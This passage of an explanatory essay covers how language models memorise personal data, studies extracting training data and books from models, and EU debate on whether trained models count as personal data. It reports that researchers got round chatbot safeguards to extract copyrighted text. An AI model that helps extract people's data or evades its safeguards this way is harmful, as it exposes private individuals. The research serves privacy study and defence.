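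The usual substitute is to run the test on articles published after the developer collected its data, which cannot be in the training set. But the model may predict these articles less well simply because they discuss newer events. A writer could also compare her published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues challenge this kind of comparison with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because Harry Potter appears so often on the rest of the web. For the same reason, a test on Mara's own home page might come out positive even if the developer had collected only other pages that give her job title. Similarly, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership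 Inference Attacks* that the tests often flag records that merely resemble one in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on a writer's text. She can watermark the text before publishing it, get the model to reproduce a long and unpredictable passage, or plant a canary, which is a random string that nobody will quote. If she picks the string at random from 1,000 equally likely ones and the model later gives hers the lowest loss, the chance of a false positive is at most 1 in 1,000. More generally, the chance is at most k/N if her string ranks among the top k of N. Mara's phone number is close to a natural canary, since its digits carry no meaning. If a model ranks it first among thousands of alternatives, the model was almost certainly trained on it, but the ranking doesn't show which page it came from.

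### Counting bits

Morris and colleagues wanted to define how much a single finished model has memorised, so they measure memorisation by compression. In information theory, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to write down, so a random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits. If a model gives Mara's number a probability of 0.001, someone who has the model needs only about 10 bits to specify it, and the model holds the other 23 bits.

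To separate this from general knowledge, they bring in a reference model, which stands for what anyone could learn about the kind of data in question:

unintended memorisation = bits needed given the reference model − bits needed given both models

Any other information the trained model holds about the text counts as generalisation. The result depends heavily on the reference. In the experiments on real text, the reference was a larger model trained on a wider collection that included the smaller model's training data. If such a reference had memorised Mara's number, the formula would count the number as generalisation.

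Random strings avoid this problem because they contain nothing general to learn. Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of random tokens and found that the total they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in another family of small models, so the figure varies between models.

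If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided evenly among 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, or roughly one bit for a page of 500 tokens. The three copies of Mara's phone number, about thirty tokens in all, would get a total of 0.06 bits, but storing the number takes 33. These figures are averages, so they don't rule out that such a model contains someone's data.

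That does not follow, because a model doesn't have to spread its capacity evenly. Storing the Pile's estimated 278,000 phone numbers at 33 bits each would take about 9 million bits, or 0.03% of the model's capacity (somewhat more if it also stored whose they were). The average shows that the model can't have memorised most of its training data, but it could still have memorised a rare record.

The same caution applies to their forecast for membership inference. They fitted a curve to small models, checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted that a simple loss test does no better than guessing once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model above would have trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. But the prediction applies to the average passage in a collection without duplicates. A passage that is unusual or appears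 many times can be far easier to detect.

### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

All these definitions assume that one can, at least in principle, remove memorisation and keep the generalisation. Feldman's 2019 paper gives a reason to doubt that this is possible without losing accuracy.

Feldman's argument starts from the long tail, the many kinds of thing that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. A collection of bird photographs has thousands of pigeons and perhaps one picture of some unusual species from behind. When a learner has seen a kind only once, it cannot tell whether that kind is merely uncommon, and so likely to turn up again, or a freak that never will. If it ignores all such examples, it will get the uncommon kinds wrong. To do as well as possible it has to memorise the labels of all of them, freaks included. In symbols,

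error ≥ best possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples the learner does not fit)

where τ depends on how common the rare kinds are. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples of 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible one, which is around 15% with ten possible labels. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), and found that memorised examples did improve accuracy on test images that looked like them.

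Only labels are at stake in this argument. Remembering that an odd photograph shows a bird is a long way from storing the photograph. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, closed much of the gap. In one of their problems, each category fixes a few features out of a long list and leaves the rest to chance. A learner with a single example of a category has no way to tell which features define it and which are accidental, so it has to keep nearly everything. They measure this as

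I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

H stands for uncertainty in bits, X for the training data, M for the model and P for the true pattern in the data. The formula measures how much the model reveals about its training data to someone who already knows the true pattern. In the problems that Brown and colleagues constructed, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must retain a fixed fraction of all the information in its training data. In a second problem, which imitates next-word prediction, such a learner must retain some examples almost whole. The theorem does not prove that an attacker could extract this information, although a simple attack on small classifiers recovered over 97% of the bits of the one-off examples.

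A learner needs to memorise less when it has more examples of the same kind. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, proved that in a basic version of the problem, where each example has d features, a learner with n such examples needs to memorise only about d/n bits. In the problem from Brown and colleagues, the amount falls faster, by a factor of four with each further example. This is why Mara's blog post differs from her phone number. A model with thousands of texts about a drug can be accurate without retaining the details of any one of them, but it has no similar examples from which to learn her phone number. On this theory, a model most needs to memorise data with few similar examples, which is also the data most likely to be private.

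### How far the theory applies to language models

The theorems assume that much of the data consists of kinds of example the learner sees only once, that the learner starts with no information about which details matter, and that its accuracy is close to the best possible with the same data. The first assumption is plausible for language, which has a long tail of rare kinds. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu add that a language model is in effect a classifier that sorts contexts by what comes next. Brown and colleagues also assume that the kinds are independent, so that learning about one doesn't help with another. They concede that this is a considerable simplification for language, since training on a million home pages helps a model predict the next one, but they expect a weaker result to hold without it.

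The theorems' most doubtful assumption about a large model is that its accuracy is near-optimal. If only 1% of 15 trillion tokens came from one-off material, and each of those carried one bit that the model couldn't work out from elsewhere, the model would need to memorise 150 billion bits. At an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold less than a fifth of that. It would therefore have to give up some accuracy on rare material, and the theorems don't determine which rare records it would keep. They explain why training pushes a model towards memorising people's details, but they can't show that it has memorised Mara's.

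The training loss and the theorems both count a failure to predict Mara's phone number as an error, just as they do a failure to predict a rare symptom. A developer who replaced every phone number in the training data with a placeholder would lose some accuracy by this measure, but almost none that users care about. The conflict between privacy and accuracy is more serious for rare information that is both personal and useful, such as the only published account of a side effect. General limits on memorisation, including differential privacy, cannot distinguish between these cases, and Feldman's analysis implies that these limits reduce accuracy most for uncommon groups.

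A model that generalises without memorising can be harder to delete people from on request. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) consider a simple learner that keeps only the leftmost positive point on a line. Two datasets can share that point but differ in the next positive one, and the learner produces the same model from both. If it then has to forget the shared point, the correct new model depends on the next point, which it has not kept. The paper proves that for learners of this kind, a model that must handle up to m deletions without access to the remaining data has to store on the order of m times as much about its training set as ordinary learning would. Nobody has shown the same for language models. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the training data, but that means keeping everyone's pages in case someone asks for theirs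 to be deleted.

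## How much about real people can be got out of large models?

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) showed that hundreds of passages of training text could be recovered from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that the same was possible with ChatGPT, a commercial product trained to hold conversations rather than continue web pages. Together the studies show that models leak some personal data. How often they do so and whom it affects are harder to measure, partly because a model can also guess personal details.

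### Email addresses and phone numbers

A person who knows nothing about anyone in the training data can still get real contact details out of a model, but cannot choose whose. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 prompts that mentioned nobody. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that occur in the Enron emails, which were part of its training data.

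Models output more personal data when the prompt is the text that precedes the data on its original page. Subramani and colleagues tested this with 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. A model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly, and one with 160 million completed 2.7%. The models got a phone number's area code right about five times as often as the whole number, and an area code can reveal roughly where someone lives. Anyone who has the preceding text usually has the page too, so this kind of leak matters most when the page has since gone offline.

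Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most such results don't show memorisation. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public collection of web pages, and tested three multilingual models trained on it. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. By their measure, the prompt already revealed about 90% of the email address in the successful cases, compared with 50% in the unsuccessful ones. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with few such hints, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

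This correction is useful but probably goes too far. A hint in the prompt does not prove that the model relied on it. If Mara's email address contains her name, a model may have memorised the address even though it could also guess it, and the filter would discard her case. The 374 Enron addresses came from prompts without hints, although a model that has learned the company's address format could guess a few by combining common names. A correct guess also matters to Mara, because a stranger can write to her either way, but removing her pages from the training data would not prevent a guess.

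A control group shows how much of an apparent leak could be prediction rather than memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from afterwards. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A phone number is also about ten tokens long, but its digits are far harder to predict than encyclopaedia prose, so a correct number is strong evidence of memorisation unless the prompt contains a similar one.

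### Books and commercial models

The largest amounts of text that researchers have extracted come from books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The researchers took a 50-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that a model would continue it with exactly the next 50 tokens. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely.

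The 2026 study of OLMo also returned to Llama 3.1 70B and compared four books with books the same authors published after the model's training data ends. A passage counted as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the later book. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 31.3% of the essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Yet within 100,000 tries a user could expect to obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. A model can thus hold information about a text that nobody could obtain by repeated prompting. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which was enough to count as memorised for every book in the study, would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second.

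Commercial chatbots add safeguards, including refusals and output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok supplied the text on request. The researchers had to get round the safeguards of the other two, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. They used different settings for each system, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less of the text. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

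The Harry Potter results are a poor guide to what a model retains about a private person, because the web contains many copies and quotations of the book. They are more informative about safeguards. If a chatbot refuses to give out Mara's phone number, the model may still hold it.

Outsiders can't settle such questions for most commercial models, because the developers keep the training data secret. Subramani and colleagues used the Pythia models largely because their training data is public. Without access to a model's training data, a researcher can't count the phone numbers in it, and so can't work out what share of them can be extracted. They also can't tell how often Mara's number appeared, whether the developer filtered out phone numbers before training, or whether a correct statement about her job was memorized or guessed.

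### What a model associates with a name

All these tests start from a known piece of text, but someone seeking to exercise her rights wants to know what the model associates with her. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a test for this called WikiMem. It uses Wikidata, a public database of facts, and has more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact about people, such as occupation, spouse and blood type.

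Suppose Mara is a pharmacist. The test takes a sentence such as "Mara Lind's occupation is pharmacist" and computes the probability that the model gives it. It then replaces her name with similar-looking ones, made by rearranging letters, and computes the average for those:

score = ln P(sentence with her name) − average of ln P(sentence with a similar name)

(Staufer's formula also includes a comparison with "this person", but that term cancels out under the study's weighting.) The test repeats this with 100 other occupations in place of "pharmacist". Many people are teachers, so "teacher" may have a high probability after any name, but the subtraction removes that advantage. If "pharmacist" gets the highest score, the model counts as having learned the association. A model with no information about Mara would rank "pharmacist" first about one time in a hundred. The test also measures the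 association's strength by comparing the true answer's lead over the runner-up with the typical gap between candidates.

Staufer applied the test to 15 open models and 200 people, half of them well known and half less so, judging by the length, page views and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. It covered each person's occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Each fact was tested in 11 wordings and scored well only if the true answer consistently came first. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others, while Mistral 7B scored 29.0% and 13.5%.

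The study concludes that memorisation rises with web presence and with model size. The evidence for web presence is consistent, but the results for the less well-known people show a more complicated relationship with size:

| Model | Parameters | Memorisation rate | People with no memorised facts, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 11.7% | 7 |
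| Pythia | 12 billion | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 18.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 6.9% | 46 |

Very small models reveal little about anyone, but the rate does not reliably increase beyond a few billion parameters. The associations do get stronger, from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 in Llama 3.1 70B. Mistral Small does so badly for its size that Staufer suspects its developer filtered the training data or removed duplicates.

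The rates also depend on how strictly one counts. If a fact counts as memorised when any one of the 11 wordings succeeds, Llama 3.1 8B scores above 80% on every kind of fact for the well-known people. Part of this is luck, since 11 independent guesses among about a hundred answers would succeed roughly one time in ten. Still, the lenient count may better fit the legal question of what someone could obtain by reasonable means, because rewording a question takes little effort.

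WikiMem has two weaknesses as evidence about someone like Mara. Even its less well-known people have entries in Wikidata, and she has none. It may also count some good guesses as memorised, since a name often suggests a person's sex, language and citizenship. The comparison with similar names should correct for this, but one of Staufer's examples turns "Jane Doe" into "Enaj Doe", which no longer sounds like a woman's name.

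### A memorised string and a known fact

A model can output both Mara's phone number and her job title. It is likely to give the number only when prompted with the words that precede it on the three pages where it appears, but many different questions can get it to give the job title.

Wei and colleagues inserted biographies into training data and found that how well a model recalled a personal detail depended on the prompt. When they gave it the biography up to the missing detail, it picked out or supplied the detail almost every time, even if the biography had appeared only 16 times in training. It was much less accurate when they gave it only the person's name. A test that varies the wording of its questions, such as WikiMem, is therefore better at detecting facts like a job title than strings like a phone number.

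Within a memorised sentence, the information about a person may be in only a few tokens. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compared models with reference models that had seen less of the same text. The 10% of tokens with the largest advantage over the reference models accounted for 30% to 89% of the total advantage. For example, if a page says "Mara's phone number is" and then gives the number, any competent model can predict "is", but only predicting the digits shows that the model has seen her page.

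A correct answer may reveal little when many people share the fact. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text after an attempt to remove particular people from them. On average, the correct nationality was still recoverable in 83% of cases, but the address in only 32% and the ID number in 31%. The correct medication was recoverable in 99%, largely because 41 of the 60 people in the data took none. A model that answers "none" may be right about someone without retaining any information about them. If a model still calls Mara a pharmacist after her pages are gone, it may just be giving a common occupation that fits the question.

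### What makes leakage more likely

Repetition has the clearest effect. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted a Wikipedia passage measurably better when the training data contained four copies of it, but verbatim recall began only at 16 copies. Mara's phone number, with three copies, falls below that level. A model with one billion parameters needed more copies than the larger one.

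Model size matters less for some kinds of data than for others. In tests by Subramani and colleagues, the share of email addresses a model completed exactly rose from 2.3% at 160 million parameters to 19.6% at 2.8 billion, and was no higher at 6.9 billion. There was no clear trend for phone numbers. Larger models may do better on email addresses because these often contain a name and a familiar domain.

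When a passage appears in training also affects how much of it a model retains. Models tend to forget passages that appear only early on. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the last quarter of training, the model retained more than when the same passages were spread over the whole run. Data added late is therefore riskier, and developers usually add some late when they fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller collection.

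Fine-tuning can also bring back personal data that a model seemed to have forgotten. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text with Enron email addresses inserted once each, and tested it at intervals with 25,000 prompts. Some addresses did not come out soon after the model had trained on them but did later, usually after it had trained on other text containing the same names. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped coming out. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training made links between names and email addresses 6 to 21 percentage points easier to recover in six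 small models.

Adding some people's data can expose others in the same way. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned one model on half of a set of addresses and another on the full set, and recovered 57 addresses from the first and 283 from the second. They extracted addresses in the smallest training set up to 7.5 times as often after adding everyone else's. Mara's exposure therefore depends partly on whether the data includes other people with similar names.

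### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Deleting the most exposed records can leave the remaining ones more exposed. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* for models that classify photographs. They trained 200,000 small models on random halves of a set of 50,000 images and used membership inference to measure how exposed each image was. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the test detected 0.1% of the 45,000 least exposed images. After they removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment, the test detected 0.6% of the same 45,000.

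Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, had no such effect, so the smaller training set was not the cause. The researchers' explanation is that the unusual images had made others look ordinary by comparison, and removing them turned the next most unusual images into outliers. This fits the theory that a model has to memorise more about an example when it has fewer similar ones to learn from.

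Borkar and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They removed every email address that their prompts had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again without them, and repeated the prompts, which extracted new addresses. It took four rounds before the prompts produced no more. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers fine-tuned five further models without removing anything, and these exposed fewer new addresses. The newly exposed addresses had been relatively easy for the original model to predict, which suggests that they were already close to being extracted.

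These experiments removed data in batches from small models, so they don't show how likely it is that deleting Mara's data alone would expose someone else. But developers may well handle deletion requests in batches, and the people who ask may be those whose data is most exposed. A developer that retrains without their data can't assume its earlier test results still hold for everyone who remains.

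### False statements about people

A model predicts the next token whether or not it has retained the relevant fact, so its false statements come from the same process as its true ones. If a sentence leads up to Mara's phone number, the most probable next tokens are digits, so the model produces digits even if it hasn't retained her number.

Some outputs are partly memorized and partly invented. A model that has memorized Mara's area code may complete it with invented digits, which makes the result more credible than a random number. If the number belongs to someone else, the mistake affects two people, since strangers looking for Mara will call the other person.

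People with little presence on the web may be especially vulnerable to wrong guesses. A model has learned fewer facts about them, so it fills more gaps with whatever is typical of people with similar names or jobs. Removing Mara's forty pages from the training data could make this worse, because the model might still answer a question about her job, but with a plausible guess instead of the correct title.

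A fabricated claim about a person can do more harm than a leaked fact. If an employer reads in a chatbot's answer that Mara lost a previous job for stealing medicines, the false answer will be as fluent as a true one, and the employer may have no reason to check it. Mara would have trouble tracing the claim because it may have no source. Like the guess about her income, the accusation is about her, although a model trained without any of her data might be just as likely to produce it.

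## Is a trained model itself personal data?

The authorities agree that what a chatbot writes about Mara is personal data. They disagree about whether the stored model behind it, a file of several billion numbers, is too. If that file contains personal data, a company that stores, copies or downloads it is processing the data and needs a legal basis, and Mara can make access or erasure requests that cover the parameters. If it contains none, her rights apply only to what goes into the model and what comes out. The answer also affects whether a model that was trained unlawfully can be used lawfully.

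### The argument that models contain no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published in July 2024 by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the fullest official case that a trained language model is not personal data. In its example, software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Training then sets how strongly these fragments are associated. "Mü" is often followed by "ller", but in other contexts it is followed by "he", forming "Mühe", the German word for effort. According to the HmbBfDI, these associations reflect patterns in the language and contain no information about a person called Mia Müller.

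The legal part of the argument depends on the words "relating to". The CJEU had not yet ruled on language models, so the authority compared them with things the court had ruled on, such as exam answers, IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. The authority argued that a model's parameters have no such targeted link to anybody. It therefore doesn't matter how easily someone could identify a person, because there is no information about a person to start from.

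Denmark's data protection authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023. According to the HmbBfDI, the Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which results from processing personal data but contains only aggregated conclusions. The comparison is close to the CJEU's remark about surveys in *Nowak*, and it describes well what a model learns about a drug from thousands of texts.

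The HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but doubted that this changed the legal position. An output may match the training data by coincidence, and an attacker needs that data to check. Nasr and colleagues had put the cost of one attack at about $200, but that covered only 25 million queries, not the expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Under EU law, a means of identification doesn't count if it takes disproportionate effort or is illegal, and the authority thought that deliberately breaking a model's safeguards might be illegal in Germany.

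On this view, data protection law doesn't apply to a model file that a company keeps on its server. If the company's chatbot generates a false statement about Mara, she can demand access, rectification or erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. The developer still has to respect her rights while training the model.

The argument about tokens would also imply that a database storing Mara's phone number holds no personal data, since no single digit is about her. The ten digits are her data because of their order and their connection to her name. In a model that has memorised the number, the parameters give those digits, in that order, a high probability after the words that precede them on her page. This links the parameters to one person, even though nobody can see the link without running the model. The example of "Mü" and "ller" describes a general pattern in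 German, and everyone agrees that this part of a model is not about anyone in particular.

The argument about effort has also become weaker. The HmbBfDI wrote mainly about fine-tuned models that reproduce training data under attack, but Subramani and colleagues extracted phone numbers from models that nobody had fine-tuned. Mara can also recognise her own number without the training data.

### The EDPB's test

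In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and said that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024 that not every such model does. Jambert and De Cicco (2025), in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, explain that national authorities must take "utmost account" of such an opinion when they decide cases, and that a binding decision may follow.

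The test begins with what the developer built the model to do. A model built to supply personal data about the people whose data trained it can never be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate that voice. The EDPB also includes any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training.

All other models need a case-by-case assessment. The EDPB rejects the idea that encoding alone makes data anonymous, since information can relate to someone even in a format that only a machine can read. A model is anonymous if two likelihoods are both insignificant "for any data subject":

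- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and
- that someone obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The test applies to any data subject, so a model that protects a million people but exposes one is not anonymous, even if the average risk is low. The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

Both likelihoods depend on the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An authority has to consider how unusual the training records are, what other information people could combine with the model, what that would cost, and how technology is likely to develop. It also has to consider people who get the model without permission, such as someone who steals it, so a developer that offers only a chatbot must still assess what someone could do with the model's parameters. However,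 an authority may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to produce the evidence. The EDPB says authorities may look at how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, and whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy. They may also ask for the ratio of training data to parameters, for audits showing that engineers carried out the design as planned, and for the results of attacks on the model, including who ran them and how. None of these items is conclusive, and a model that withstands one known attack may still be vulnerable to others. If an authority can't confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

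The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has turned this into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer first checks for warning signs, such as names and exact dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data. In most cases, these signs mean it must attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. In one example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical data as equally exposed, or try harder attacks to find out how exposed it is.

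A developer may wrongly conclude that its model is anonymous, or someone may invent a better attack. If anyone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the CNIL expects the developer to consider whether it has had a data breach, which it may have to report within 72 hours. A developer that tested properly and could not have foreseen the new attack is not necessarily at fault.

### The argument that models often are personal data

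Some scholars had argued for years that the law should treat certain models as personal data. In *Algorithms that remember* (2018), Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards based their case on model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct information about the people in its training data. They likened a model vulnerable to such attacks to pseudonymised data, where a code replaces each name. Such data is still personal for anyone who can link the codes to people.

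*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) extends the argument to language models and replies to the authorities in Hamburg and Denmark. It points out that a photograph stored as a JPEG file is personal data even though nobody can see a face in the bytes. A model differs from a statistical report because a user can type in a person's name and get back information about that person. A model's answers are probabilistic and often wrong, but this doesn't prevent the model from being personal data, since personal data need not be accurate.

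Nolte and colleagues' last reply is an experiment with GPT-J, the open model that had also produced the Enron addresses. The model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They then edited its parameters so that it produced "Macron" instead, which they take as proof that the model stores facts about people. After the edit, a reworded prompt still produced "Trump". The experiment is good evidence that the association was in the parameters, but it concerns one of the most written-about people in the world, and a model can store his name without storing anything about Mara.

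If models contain personal data, researchers would need a legal basis to upload a model to a public site or download one. The most serious breaches of the GDPR carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To answer a person's request for access to their data, a developer might have to prompt the model repeatedly about that person and explain that the results are incomplete and may be false. Nolte and colleagues suspect that dislike of these consequences leads authorities to deny that models contain personal data. They argue, surely correctly, that the difficulty of complying with a law has no bearing on whether it applies.

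Opinion in practice remains divided. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, held a consultation on the question in summer 2025. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), who work for the BfDI, report on the 30 submissions it evaluated, more than half of them from business. A sixth of respondents held that language models are never anonymous, a sixth that they always are, and two thirds that it depends on the risk in each case. Public bodies also disagreed, with one writing that it treats language models as not anonymous in principle and another calling them abstract mathematics and therefore always anonymous. Bortnikov and Gosten note that the latter view contradicts the EDPB's opinion.

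### Could a model trained on the open web pass?

In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes that such a model is not anonymous under any realistic circumstances. He explains that a developer can't filter out all the personal data, because whether something is personal often depends on facts outside the text. A phone number may belong to a public office or a private individual, and a cruel description may come from a short story or a harassment campaign. He adds that failing to protect 0.01% of the people in a web-scale dataset would put half a million people at risk.

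Extraction studies support him. Subramani and colleagues recovered phone numbers at a rate of 4%. If that rate held for every phone number in the Pile, a model given the preceding text could complete about 11,000 of them.

Famous people are an even simpler obstacle to calling a model anonymous, because politicians and actors are data subjects too. Some respondents to the BfDI considered the risk low, arguing that models output only public figures' data and that such people have different expectations of privacy. That may be a reason to judge the processing lawful, but the EDPB's test for anonymity has no exception for public figures. Any model that can output the president's name because it learned it in training appears to fail the test. If its developer also designed it to answer questions about people, it may fail at the first step, before anyone has tested it.

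"Insignificant" does leave some room. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), one example concerns someone who uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right, but can't tell which. Since that doesn't identify anybody with enough confidence, it doesn't count against the dataset. A model that mixes a few true incomes with many invented ones might benefit from the same reasoning. It would help less with phone numbers, because anyone can call them to check. (The guidelines are a draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the consultation.)

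The draft also resolves a problem in the 2024 opinion, in which the EDPB wanted evidence that a model's outputs do not relate to the people whose data trained it. Taken literally, that test would fail a model that guessed Mara's income from her writing style, merely because one of her pages was in the training data. The EDPB now counts an inference about a person against a dataset or model only if the inference relies on that person's data. For example, someone might infer that Connor likes green from the statement that green is a popular colour. The inference is Connor's personal data, but the statement is not.

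When nobody can trace how a model reached its answer, the EDPB suggests comparing the model with a second one, trained the same way on the same data but with everything about the person removed. If an inference about Mara works equally well from both models, it comes from knowledge about people in general, and the model doesn't relate to her because of that inference. This is the difference test, though the EDPB doesn't call it that. It excludes the guess about Mara's income, but not her phone number.

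So a general-purpose model trained on the open web will almost certainly fail the test, and the models that pass will be narrower ones whose training data someone has been able to check. But failing the test shows only that the model contains somebody's personal data. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as containing personal data as a whole unless its holder treats the parts separately. Nobody can easily separate the parts of a model, so its developer would have GDPR duties for the entire file. Mara's right to erasure, however, covers only data about her, and the presence of the president's name in the parameters doesn't show that her phone number is there too.

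### Whose hands the model is in

The Swiss law firm VISCHER took a middle position within days of Hamburg's paper. Its *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) argues that the prompt makes identification possible. A model reveals what it has learned about people only in response to the right input, much as pseudonymised data reveals names only to someone with the key. The law considers only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, so the same model contains personal data only for users who are likely to enter such a prompt.

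The firm illustrates this with Donald Trump's date of birth, 14 June 1946. Common models give the date when asked about Trump, and his name when asked about the date. When asked who was born in June 1946, they sometimes name people who were born at other times. VISCHER also observes that a program can produce personal data without containing any, for example by combining names and birthdays at random. By the same reasoning, an accusation that a chatbot invents against Mara need not have been in the model beforehand.

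This approach fits the CJEU's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. It also keeps people from becoming controllers because of a model they don't know is on their computer. Its weakness is that it relies on the user's interest in identifying someone. The EDPB warns against taking a lack of motivation into account, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people may identify someone by accident. Typing a name into a chatbot also takes so little effort that it is hard to call unlikely.

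Unlike a key, a prompt can also contain much of the information it is used to retrieve. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the successful prompts had already revealed most of the email address, so little of it had to come from the model. The comparison with a key works best when the prompt contains only a name and the answer is something unpredictable, such as a phone number.

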